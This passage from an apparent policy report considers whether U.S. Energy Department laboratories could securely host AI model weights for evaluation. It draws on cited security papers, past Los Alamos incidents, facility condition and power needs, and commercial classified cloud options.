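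They call the Energy Department and its laboratories "natural starting points" for secure AI development, because the laboratories already guard Restricted Data and nuclear materials. This is plausible, since the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites government rules for intelligence facilities, radio-shielded rooms and protected cables, all familiar at a weapons laboratory.

But Gekker and colleagues argue that the laboratories' infrastructure could be expanded to support AI development; they do not claim it is ready now. They also write about building models securely, whereas an evaluator only needs to guard a copy for a few weeks. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing and could gain business from the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and reviewers with no financial stake checked the paper for bias.

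### How partnerships could expose the laboratories

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), focuses more on the risk to the laboratories' own secrets. Classified nuclear weapons systems are on isolated networks, though these are not immune to attack. The unclassified research systems around them are less protected, and AI projects often use those systems to prepare data or train models. An intruder looking for a company's AI secrets could therefore come across useful information about nuclear work.

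CSIS also warns that officials might mistake ordinary commercial spying for preparation to attack nuclear systems and retaliate too strongly. There is no known case of this, and fear of such retaliation might deter some spies.

The more ordinary danger is that attackers will break into one of the laboratory's partners instead of the laboratory itself. CSIS points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data. It wants strict identity checks for anyone who uses the planned American Science Cloud, a system for sharing laboratory data, and the most sensitive data kept at the laboratories. It also recommends that the government treat AI developers as critical infrastructure, which would give them more intelligence about threats and faster help after an attack.

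These warnings are about scientific partnerships, which work by sharing data widely. An evaluation can be much more closed. The developer delivers the weights, a small team tests them on an isolated machine, and only a report comes out. The laboratory would lose much of that advantage if it put the evaluators' computers on the same network as its Genesis projects.

### The security record and the buildings

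An isolated network doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives in 2000, as Gallo recounts. Mishandled classified data also contributed to the lab's seven-month, $370 million shutdown in 2004.

Both incidents are more than 20 years old, and the laboratory has a different contractor now. They remain relevant because weights are easy to carry. A model with five trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up five terabytes and fits on a single portable drive. A laboratory that hosts weights should require two people to be present whenever anyone copies them, and should disable the ports on the machine that stores them.

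The 2004 shutdown also shows the risk of relying on one site. If Los Alamos were the only place that could run classified nuclear-related tests on AI models, a problem in an unrelated part of the laboratory could stop the tests for months while developers kept releasing models. Livermore could keep a second copy of the tests and a few trained staff at little extra cost.

The age of the buildings is a less serious concern. According to a 2024 report by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, the national laboratories' facilities were 46 years old on average, near the end of their planned life of 40 to 50 years, and "nearly 40 percent of DOE facilities have been rated as substandard or inadequate" for the department's mission. That rating covers the general condition of all the department's facilities, so it is poor evidence about the security of any particular computer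 room.

Power and cooling needs could affect where evaluators work. A hundred modern AI chips and their supporting equipment draw roughly 200 kilowatts, and an old building may not have enough power or cooling for them. The laboratories' supercomputer halls have both, but space there is valuable. Evaluators also need secure offices nearby where they can read the results.

The government could also rent secure computing. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Leidos, a defense contractor, are preparing an AI cloud in data centers accredited for intelligence secrets. That cloud would presumably need the Energy Department's approval to hold Restricted Data, but the NNSA already has a cloud system for secret nuclear data, which it set up with Amazon.
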